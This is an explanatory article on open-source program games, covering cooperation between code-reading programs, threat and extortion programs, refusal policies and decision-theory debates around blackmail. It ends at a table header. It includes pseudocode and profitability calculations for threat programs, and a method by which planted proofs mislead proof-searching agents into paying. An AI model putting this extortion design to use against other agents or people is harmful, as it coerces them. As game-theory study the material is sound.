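# Threatening and threat-resistant programs in open-source games

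## Games between programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other program's source code and returns an action for the player who submitted it. Economists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1980s, mainly to learn when self-interested players can cooperate. The games also allow extortion, because one player can submit a program that punishes the other for refusing a demand. The other player can submit a program that refuses all demands.

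Researchers use these games to model AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts (programs that execute an agreement automatically) and institutions with transparent rules (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). Critch, Dennis and Russell, who named open-source game theory, give the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws before dealing with it (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

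### Payoffs, equilibria and commitments

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which weight each possible payoff by its probability. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

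The best-known example of an inefficient equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with Alice's first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice's payoff is one higher if she defects, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

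Alice could promise to cooperate if Bob does, but she would still gain by breaking the promise, and Bob knows it. The players lack a commitment, which is a step that fixes a player's later action even if the player would by then prefer to act differently. Commitments can be conditional. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, where each party's commitment to honor it depends on the other party's. It also gives the example of a clause in which a seller promises to match any competitor's lower price. The clause removes the gain from undercutting, so sellers who adopt it can all charge the monopoly price.

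A program in a program game is a very general conditional commitment, because its condition can be anything computable from the other player's code. If Alice submits program A and Bob submits program B, then A takes B's code as input and returns the action A(B), while B takes A's code and returns B(A). The payoff table of the underlying game then determines what each player gets. Alice receives u(A(B), B(A)), where u is her payoff function.

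The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. For Alice, this means that no replacement A′ makes u(A′(B), B(A′)) larger than u(A(B), B(A)). *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term, which amounts to a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs. A′ appears twice in the first expression because Bob's program reads Alice's, so changing her program may also change Bob's action, whereas in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma her choice has no effect on his.

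Both programs also have to finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this with a programming language that has no loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a convention under which a program that never stops counts as having defected.

### The code-matching program

The simplest way to sustain cooperation is for a program to cooperate if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Howard called this program MIRROR, and later authors often call it CliqueBot. In a closing note, Howard credited R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario with the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz reproduced it in 2004 as an example of program equilibrium.

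If Alice and Bob both submit the code-matching program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program detects the difference and defects, so she can get at most 1. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium even though the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect. Two programs that always defect form another program equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 1 by switching programs.

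Howard's code-matching program can recognize a copy of itself without storing its full text, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on. The first half of the program consists of instructions, and the second half repeats those instructions inside quotation marks. The instructions tell the computer to check that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC, an early programming language. He also imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five programs that always defect, with every program playing every other once. Each code-matching program scores 13 points and each defector scores 9.

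The method's weakness is that it compares programs literally. Howard pointed out that a programmer could insert a few extra spaces and get a program that still recognizes its own copies but defects against the original. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds the case of two players who write the same program in different languages. They too would defect, for no reason either would endorse.

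### Simulation and proof

A more robust program responds to what the other program does and ignores how it was written. It could, for instance, simulate the other program and copy its move, but two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its simulated move. When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has probability ε of ending it by cooperating, and every earlier program then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. With Howard's payoffs, a player who always defects against this program can expect 1.10, compared with the 2 available from cooperating.

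A program can also search for a proof about its opponent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it looks as if they should wait for each other and then defect. Critch reports having seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out what two FairBots do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate, then they do cooperate. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch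 extended the result to programs that search only for proofs of limited length, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have built a machine-checked version of the theory in the proof language Lean.

Cooper and colleagues note that proofs may be infeasible when the opponent is something like a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it. Language models can also read programs directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model answered correctly in 88% of cases, and in 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

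### Why threats are a different problem

All of these programs help players reach an outcome that both want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, and the difficulty is reaching it without being exploited. A player gains nothing by refusing to cooperate. If Alice submits a program that always defects, Bob's best reply is to defect too, and she gets 1 instead of the 2 she could have had from mutual cooperation.

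The contrast is not absolute, because programs can randomize. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice might insist on cooperating only 60% of the time while Bob always cooperates, which gives her 2.4 and Bob 1.2. Bob still does better than the 1 he gets from mutual defection, so the players can disagree about which efficient outcome to reach, and each would like to commit to a favorite. This disagreement is peripheral to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is the whole problem when one player threatens the other.

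Chicken is the simplest game with this structure. It takes its name from a contest in which two people drive toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. The numbers below are illustrative, again with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Alice goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is efficient. In each of the two Nash equilibria where nobody randomizes, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Alice prefers the one in which Bob swerves, and Bob prefers the other. If Alice commits to going straight and Bob learns of it in time, his best reply is to swerve. Bob can make the same commitment, and if both do, they crash.

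Open code does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose both players submit a version of the code-matching program that swerves if the codes are equal and otherwise goes straight. Both get 2, and a player who deviates gets at most 1, so this is a program equilibrium. A program that always goes straight, paired with one that always swerves, is also a program equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 1. A general theorem by Tennenholtz shows that programs can sustain many other outcomes too. The players can crash if they prepare for different equilibria. If Alice submits the program that always goes straight and Bob submits the code-matching one, Bob's program sees that the codes differ and also goes straight, so the cars collide even though both programs work as intended.

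### The button case

A threat is a commitment to do something costly to oneself and harmful to the other player unless the other player concedes. (This definition isn't enough to tell threats apart from prices and ordinary hazards, which depends on what the first player would have done anyway.) The threatener makes the demand, and the target must meet it or refuse. The threatener needs to commit because carrying out the threat is costly. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, contrasts defending one's own country with threatening to fight abroad. Everyone expects a country to defend its homeland, even if it never announces that it will. A threat to fight abroad at great cost is harder to believe, so the government that makes it has to persuade others that it would follow through.

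*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, gives a small numerical example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally, so their payoffs are amounts of money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 and threatens to press the button if Bob does not pay.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
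|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Both players prefer either of the first two outcomes to the third, but like the drivers in Chicken, they disagree about which of the two is better. Their positions are less equal than the drivers', because only Alice has a button, and pressing it costs Bob $20 for every dollar it costs her. But Bob's payment gives Alice her reason to make the threat.

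If Alice has no means of commitment, the threat is weak. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob can expect her not to press it. With a program, Alice can commit by writing the punishment into the code before Bob answers. The program can press the button after a refusal with a fixed probability p, called the punishment probability, which is 0.2 in the button case. If Bob refuses, he has an 80% chance of keeping $10,000 and a 20% chance of being left with nothing, so his expected holding is $8,000, compared with $9,000 if he pays.

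That calculation takes Alice's program as given, but Bob also submits a program, and Alice's can read it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers the extreme case in which both sides can predict each other perfectly, and finds two lines of reasoning that seem equally plausible at first. Bob might commit to refusing, and then Alice foresees that a threat would gain her nothing and doesn't make one. Or Alice might commit to punishing refusal, and then Bob foresees the punishment and pays.

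## How a threatening program works

Bob can foresee a punishment only if Alice submits a program that will carry it out. She can write one that threatens everybody, or one that first reads Bob's code and leaves him alone if he would refuse. The choice affects how much she loses by making the threat and whether Bob has any reason to give in.

### Two kinds of threat program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each program returned a single action. The button case has several moves, so Alice's and Bob's programs take turns. Alice's simpler option is the unconditional threat program, which punishes a refusal with probability p whatever Bob's code says. With p = 0.2 it runs as follows:

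```
UNCONDITIONAL THREAT PROGRAM
1. Demand $1,000.
2. If Bob pays, stop.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below 0.2, press the button.
```

The selective threat program threatens Bob only if he would pay, so it begins by examining his code:

```
SELECTIVE THREAT PROGRAM
1. Read Bob's code.
2. Predict Bob's answer to a demand from this program.
   If the prediction is "refuse", stop.
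3. Demand $1,000.
4. If Bob pays, stop.
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
6. If the number is below 0.2, press the button.
```

Predicting Bob's response is the difficult step. His program also reads Alice's and may respond differently to different threateners, so Alice's program has to predict his response to its own code. It can reproduce its own text by Howard's method of quotation, and then simulate Bob's program, search for a proof about it or pass it to a language model. If Bob's program tries to predict Alice's in the same way, the two predictions may never finish, so Alice has to decide what her program does when time runs out. If it makes no threat, Bob can protect himself by writing code too tangled to analyze. If it threatens anyway, it will threaten everyone with such code, however they would respond.

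Commitments that depend on each other can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, such as the text of the advertisement, and not to the resulting action. In the button case, the order of moves prevents a contradiction. Bob's answer depends on Alice's code, and her last step depends on his answer, so any two programs that finish running produce a definite outcome.

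The two threat programs give Bob opposite incentives. If he expects the unconditional program, he should submit code that pays, because refusing would cost him $2,000 on average. If he expects the selective program, he should submit a refusal program (one that never concedes to a threat), because it will never receive a demand. The selective program therefore makes money only from targets who did not plan for it. A typical victim is a program that waits for a demand and then pays if paying costs less than the expected punishment. Paying is sensible once the demand has arrived, but Alice makes the demand only because she can predict that the program will pay.

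### When the target pays and when the threat profits

Let d be the demand, h the harm that the punishment does to the target, and c its cost to the threatener. In the button case d is $1,000, h is $10,000 and c is $500. A target who pays loses d. A target who refuses loses h with probability p, which is an expected loss of p × h. A risk-neutral target, who cares only about the expected amount of money, will pay if

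p × h > d.

In the button case this means that p must exceed 0.1. If Bob especially dreads losing everything, he will pay at a lower probability.

Other considerations raise the threshold. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in can encourage other people to make threats. If paying Alice led to one further $1,000 demand that Bob also had to meet, conceding would cost him $2,000, and p would have to exceed 0.2. Bob may also doubt that Alice's program will run as shown. Let q be the probability he gives to it doing so, and suppose that otherwise nobody presses the button. He then pays only if q × p × h > d. At p = 0.2 the threat works if q is above 50%, and at p = 1 it works if q is above 10%. If p is barely above 0.1, the threat works only if Bob is almost certain that the program is genuine.

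Alice also has to consider targets who refuse whatever she does. Suppose a share r of all targets are like this and the rest pay. The unconditional program collects d from each target who pays, and each refusal costs it an average of p × c. It makes a profit if

(1 − r) × d > r × p × c.

Solving for r gives the break-even share of refusers, d / (d + p × c). The last column below shows Alice's average result per target if 80% refuse.

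| Punishment probability | Average cost of a refusal | Break-even share of refusers | Result if 80% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 66.7% | −$200 |
| 0.2 | $100 | 90.9% | +$120 |
| Just above 0.1 | About $50 | 95.2% | About +$160 |

If between 66.7% and 95.2% of targets refuse, Alice can profit from a randomized threat but not from one that is certain. Above 95.2%, she cannot profit from any unconditional threat.

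The selective program has no break-even share if its predictions are right, because it never threatens anyone who would refuse. Even with mistakes, it can make a profit where the unconditional program loses money. Suppose 95% of targets refuse, p is 0.2, and the program misjudges one target in ten, which is close to the error rate that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured for the best language model. On average, it collects $45 per target and spends $9.50 punishing refusers it mistook for payers. The unconditional program collects $50 per target and spends $95.

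Retaliation makes both programs less attractive. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob always presses it when Alice presses hers, Alice's button effectively costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob now stands to lose slightly more by refusing, but Alice's break-even share falls from 66.7% to 28.6% at p = 1, and from 90.9% to 66.7% at p = 0.2.

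### Leaving the punishment to chance

Deliberately weakening a threat may seem odd. Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise is a burden to its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat is a burden when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess, but making a threat larger than necessary has no extra downside if the target complies.

Threateners have reason to moderate their threats because threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the message may not have arrived. The target may already have made a commitment, or may be unable to comply. If the only available threat is too large, the threatener can reduce it by randomizing. For example, a person who has only a grenade, but would rather threaten with tear gas, can threaten a percentage chance that the grenade will explode.

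Schelling derived the same two conditions in different units and concluded that the threatener should choose the lowest probability of punishment that still works. That probability is d/h, so a smaller demand needs a smaller probability. Suppose Alice demands only $100. If she always punishes refusal, each refusal costs her $500, and she loses money once more than 16.7% of targets refuse. If she punishes with probability just above 0.01, each refusal costs her about $5 on average, and she loses money only once more than about 95.2% refuse. At the lowest workable probability, this break-even share is h/(h + c), so it is the same for a demand of $1,000.

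This result assumes that every target who can be persuaded has the same threshold. In Schelling's example, a given risk of prison deters burglars who steal for money but not those who steal for fun. If thresholds instead vary from target to target, some targets will stop giving in as p is lowered. A target with only $4,000 to lose would refuse the $1,000 demand unless p were above 0.25, so Alice's usual p of 0.2 would be too low.

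Accidents are another reason for the threatener to keep the probability of punishment low. A gun can go off before the victim has had time to comply, and a watchdog may bite people who are not trespassing. Schelling assumes that the risk of such an accident rises with the probability of punishment. In software, the accident might be a bug that records a payment as a refusal. Such bugs also weaken the target's reason to pay, because paying no longer guarantees safety. If Alice's program misread half of all payments, Bob would pay only if p were above 0.18.

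People have trouble making this kind of threat believable. Someone who says "I may punish you" admits they still have a choice, and the target can guess that they will choose not to punish because it would hurt them too. In what Schelling calls "the threat that leaves something to chance", the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. His main example is limited war between nuclear powers, which creates a risk of general war that neither government can fully remove. A government has to create this risk by doing something that makes events harder to control, and can't create it just by announcing that its readiness for all-out war has gone up from 2% to 7%.

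*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a conflict in which neither side can commit to future actions. A blackmailer who can do harm only once gets nothing. But a potential aggressor who can take a visible action with a small chance of starting a war may be able to extract everything the victim has to gain from peace, even if war would hurt them both.

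### What code adds and what it still needs

A program can make a stated probability credible, which Schelling's government could not do. Bob can see the number 0.2 in Alice's code and confirm that refusing leads to a random draw. The program will also still run as written after he refuses. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, note that if nobody can reprogram a software agent during an interaction, the agent is itself a commitment to its specification.

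Showing the code has a disadvantage for Alice, too. Schelling describes a country that has to reveal a secret weapon to prove that it works, which helps the enemy prepare a defense. Similarly, if Alice's program is selective, Bob can learn from reading it that she never threatens people who refuse.

The random number has to be unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues discuss a game in which one player must punish the other by choosing evenly between two actions. If the player makes the random choice before submitting a commitment device, the other player's device can read which punishment is coming. Alice's program has the same weakness if it produces its "random" number by a fixed calculation from a starting value in the code. Bob's program can run the same calculation before deciding whether to pay. It then refuses in the 80% of cases where no punishment would follow and pays in the 20% where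 punishment is certain. Alice collects an average of $200 instead of $1,000.

Alice must also be unable to rig the draw, because once Bob has refused, she too would prefer that the button not be pressed. Kalai and colleagues use jointly controlled lotteries, in which both players contribute to the random result. For instance, Alice's and Bob's programs could each secretly choose a whole number from 0 to 4, then reveal their numbers at the same time. Alice's program would press the button if the sum were divisible by 5, which has a probability of exactly 0.2 if at least one of the numbers is truly random.

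A lottery like this protects each player from the other, but after a refusal both players want the button left unpressed. If both programs always choose 1, it will never be pressed. A public source of randomness that neither player influences, such as a lottery drawn after Bob has answered, would make the threat more reliable.

A public draw would also let outsiders check that Alice's program punishes as often as it should. Her record alone is weak evidence. A program that punishes one refusal in five will let ten refusals in a row go unpunished about 11% of the time, so outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from a program that never punishes. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, restrict their analysis to commitments without randomness partly because it is hard to convince people that someone will obey a randomizing device.

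Finally, Bob must be confident that the code he reads is the code that will run, and that Alice can't switch it off. A smart contract can assure him of this for money it controls, but not for a physical button, which Alice could disconnect. If Bob thinks the chance that she would disconnect it is above 50%, the program with p = 0.2 no longer gives him a reason to pay.

### Planting a proof in the target's reasoning

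Some attacks exploit the way a target reasons and need no real punishment. Suppose Bob's program looks for a proof of what Bob would get from each action, then takes the action with the best result. *Decision Theories*, an essay about a tournament between programs that read each other's code, shows how this can go wrong. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. A program choosing between $1 and $10 might therefore prove that it will take the $1, deduce that "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and take the $1 for that reason. The reasoning is consistent, and the false-looking statement about the $10 is called a spurious counterfactual.

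*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that other code can mislead in this way. The agent roughly follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice. It accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and acts on its conclusion. In the original example, the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

The same construction would work in the button case. Suppose Alice's program contains no punishment at all, so Bob would keep his $10,000 if he refused. Let X be the statement "if Bob's program pays, Bob has $9,000, and if it does not pay, he has at most $9,000." Alice's code contains a search that goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and then passes that proof to Bob's program. The argument has four steps:

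1. If X has a proof, Alice's search finds it, and Bob's program checks it and pays.
2. If Bob's program pays, X is true. The part about paying is correct, and the part about not paying is true because its condition is false.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof. Alice's search finds it, and Bob's program pays.

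Bob loses $1,000 to a threat with p = 0, even though his program makes no logical mistake. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, attributed this to the search ignoring every proof except the misleading one and the agent acting on whatever the search returns.

A target that searches for its own proofs may also be vulnerable. cousin_it points out that attaching a long computation to one action lengthens any genuine proof about that action but adds almost nothing to a spurious proof, which can leave the computation out. Alice could put such a computation after the line that handles refusals. A target that tries short proofs first might then prove that refusal is disastrous before it finds the actual result of refusing.

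It is less clear how far the trick extends. *Decision Theories* credits a commenter, gRR, with showing that malicious code in the game itself can fool an agent whose own proof search is sound. But cousin_it questioned an essential step in a version that gRR posted, and rightly, since the step overlooks statements that are true only because their condition is false. The original construction is also slow. It goes through all proofs in order, which takes exponential time, and cousin_it did not know how to build the misleading proof directly.

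The trick has no effect on a program that refuses without searching for proofs, or on one that ignores proofs from strangers. A program that does search for proofs can also follow a rule that commenters on *Decision Theories* call "playing chicken with inconsistency". If the program proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If Bob's program followed this rule and proved that it would not refuse, it would refuse, so no such proof can exist in a consistent proof system. Benson-Tilsen (2014) later studied formally how too much self-knowledge affects such agents.

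Another defense is for Bob's program to prove only what Alice's program will do in response to each answer, then look up Bob's payoff in a table. *Decision Theories* finds no simple way to exploit this method in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the method requires a reliable payoff table, and spurious counterfactuals could still lead Bob's program to defect against its own copy.

### Extortion by reward

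A threatener can also promise a reward to somebody else instead of threatening punishment. In the scheme that Ramírez and colleagues analyze, an outsider demands a fee from a player and commits to adding a bonus for a particular action if the player refuses, which changes the game to that player's disadvantage. Here is their main example, with Alice as the outsider, Bob as her target and Carol as the other player. The payoffs are in euros, with Bob's first.

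| | Carol plays left | Carol plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bob plays bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bob does better with bottom and Carol does better with right, whatever the other does, so each gets 10. Alice now demands €2 from Bob. If he declines, she will give Carol €3 whenever Carol plays left. With the bonus, Carol would get 11 from left and only 10 from right, so she would switch and Bob would get 6. Bob therefore does better by paying Alice and keeping 8. The threat would work with any demand below €4 and any bonus above €2.

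The bonus can even go to Bob himself. In a variant of the game, Carol gets 6 from left and 4 from right when Bob plays top. Alice threatens to give Bob €3 whenever he plays top unless he pays her €2. If he refuses, top becomes his better action whatever Carol does. Carol can see this and plays left, which leaves Bob with 7 including the bonus. He would have 8 if he paid Alice the €2.

Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25% of all games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable to the version that rewards the other player, and 16.7% to the version that rewards the target. The vulnerable games have only one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and at least one player gets their best possible outcome there. Chicken is not vulnerable because it has more than one equilibrium. Games in which both players get their best outcome are the most vulnerable, because the extortionist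 can target either of them. Ramírez and colleagues warn that bots could search public blockchains for suitable games and make these offers automatically through smart contracts.

Like an ordinary threat, the scheme loses money when too many targets refuse. In the example with Carol's bonus, each refusal costs Alice €3 and each success brings her €2, so she breaks even when 40% of targets refuse. The risk is greater if the extortionist is one of the players. If Carol makes the offer that rewards Bob for playing top and he declines to pay, she ends up with 3 instead of 10, so she breaks even when only 22% of targets refuse.

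The analysis also assumes that Bob and Carol cannot make commitments, which open code would let them do. Bob can respond to the offer that rewards him for playing top by submitting a program that always plays bottom. Carol then has no reason to play left, and he keeps his €10. He can respond to the offer to Carol with a program that plays bottom if hers plays right and top if hers plays left. She would then get only €7 for playing left, including the bonus, so she stays with right unless Alice raises the bonus above €6. Bob's defense is itself a threat, because his program would give up €2 to punish Carol if she played left.

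## Programs that always refuse

Bob's simplest defense against threats is the refusal program, which could run as follows:

```
REFUSAL PROGRAM
1. Read the other player's demand or offer.
2. If it is a threat, do not pay.
3. Otherwise, accept it if Bob gains by accepting.
```

The second line assumes that the program can recognize a threat, which is difficult. We first consider what Bob gains if it can.

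### When refusal pays

Suppose Alice submits the selective threat program. Bob's refusal program then protects him in three steps:

1. Alice's program reads Bob's code and finds that he won't pay, whatever the punishment probability.
2. A demand would therefore earn her nothing, and punishing his refusal would cost her $100 on average.
3. Her program stops without making a demand, and Bob keeps his $10,000.

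A program that pays would have received the demand, so the refusal program saves Bob $1,000 even though it never has to refuse anything.

This protection depends on Alice's program checking Bob's code. Against the unconditional threat program, refusing costs him an average of $2,000, compared with $1,000 for paying. (Alice may choose that program even though refusals cost her money, because she can reason about committing first just as Bob does.)

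Bob has to choose his program without knowing which kind he will meet. Let f be the chance that a target who refuses receives a threat, and g the chance that a target who pays receives one. Refusing is the better policy if

f × p × h < g × d.

In the button case, refusing therefore costs less than paying only if refusers receive threats less than half as often as payers. If Alice is equally likely to submit either threat program, and the selective one never makes mistakes, both policies cost Bob $1,000 on average. If punishment were certain, refusers would have to receive threats less than a tenth as often as payers. Prediction errors also affect the losses. A selective program that misjudges one target in ten costs a refuser $200 on average and a payer $900.

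Bob must also be unable to replace his program once a demand arrives. If he could, Alice would have to predict Bob himself, who might well give in because he would rather pay $1,000 than risk losing everything. People without programs can bind themselves by giving themselves more to lose by conceding. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the US policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands. Because the policy is public, a government that paid would lose credibility as well as money.

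### Causal and functional decision theory

Bob's program may have no fixed rule about threats and instead decide how to respond when it receives a demand. Its response then depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Once Alice's program has made its demand, Bob loses less on average by paying than by refusing, so a CDT agent pays. Under CDT's traditional rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, given that it takes that action. An EDT agent also pays here.

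Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion among AI researchers, summarizes it as choosing the action you would have committed to before making any observations. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a closely related theory, FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a function that others may also have computed to predict it. It chooses the output that would lead to the best results, taking into account the effect on those predictions.

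Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target's response perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

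CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the blackmailer contacts them, they must choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she targets them. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of its decision function. If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer predicts that and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she predicts that and never starts the program. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand.

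The same reasoning applies when the blackmailer makes mistakes. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent still refuses. At error rates above 0.1%, it would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.) This is the same condition as Bob's, but the harm is much larger relative to the demand.

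EDT agents are also vulnerable to a letter that contains no threat. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He then writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. An EDT agent pays because, given that it has the letter, paying means the house is sound. But the payment has no effect on the termites, so CDT and FDT agents refuse.

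Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT and EDT agents would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse mechanical blackmail. Submitting a program in an open-source game gives them that chance. Bob's choice of code causally determines whether Alice's selective program makes a demand, so even a causal decision theorist would submit the refusal program if selective threateners were common enough. The theories differ on what a program should do if it is still computing its response when the demand arrives.

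### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep quiet about the victim's indiscretion, which would ruin the victim if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in the future.

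Schwarz thinks a blackmail victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed, since avoiding blackmail is no longer one of their options.

A commenter named James replied in 2022 that an FDT agent would often pay the $1. If ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in 100,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targeted one in 10,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, so the agent would pay. Schwarz answered that he can assume a more reliable blackmailer. That restores his example, but it also means that fewer than one refuser in 100,000 is ever blackmailed.

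The remaining disagreement is about how to measure success. Schwarz compares how agents do in a given situation, however it came about, and by that measure the agent who pays does far better. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the demands an agent never receives. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should count them too, but doesn't think this settles what is rational. He also concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

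Bob is in the engineer's position when he chooses a program, so Schwarz's objection gives him no reason to submit one that pays. But Schwarz is right that if a demand arrives anyway, refusing will leave Bob worse off than paying would. Bob has to accept that risk when he submits his program.

One of Schwarz's commenters quotes another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu. It says that someone who seems to be facing blackmail may exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning, and by refusing would protect the real person. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real. That response is less convincing for a program, because Alice's program may simulate how Bob's reacts to a demand before deciding whether to make one. If Bob's program can't tell the simulation from a real demand, even a CDT agent may refuse. Suppose that the real run would pay if Alice made the demand. Refusing in the simulation then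 saves Bob $1,000, while refusing in reality costs him an extra $1,000 on average, so the agent should refuse if it thinks it is more likely than not in a simulation. This argument doesn't apply if Alice predicts Bob's behavior without running his code.

Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. In the button case, the humiliation of giving in would have to feel worse to Bob than losing another $1,000, or another $9,000 if punishment were certain. James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. A proud agent also has to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, or it will take offense when a seller names a price.

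Schwarz's other main complaint is that FDT is incomplete. To apply it, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, and nobody has explained in general how to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The gap matters less when Bob is choosing a program, because he can write one version that pays and one that refuses, then work out how a given threat program would treat each.

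### Telling threats from prices, warnings and hazards

A program that refused every demand for money would be useless in ordinary life. Shops demand payment, banks repossess houses and governments fine people, and Bob would be foolish to ignore them all. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Vladimir Nesov points out that threats and trades can have identical payoffs. Not blowing up someone's car looks like a gift if the alternative is blowing it up. Nesov suspects that people call a deal blackmail when they have already judged by intuition that they should reject it. If so, the rule "refuse blackmail" relies mostly on that intuition to identify which deals to refuse, and a program doesn't have it.

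Three obvious tests for a threat are whether carrying it out would lower the payoff of whoever does it, whether it is meant to influence the target, and whether it would leave the target worse off than if the other party had done nothing. The table applies these tests to some typical cases.

| Case | Costly to carry out? | Meant to influence Bob? | Worse than if the other party did nothing? |
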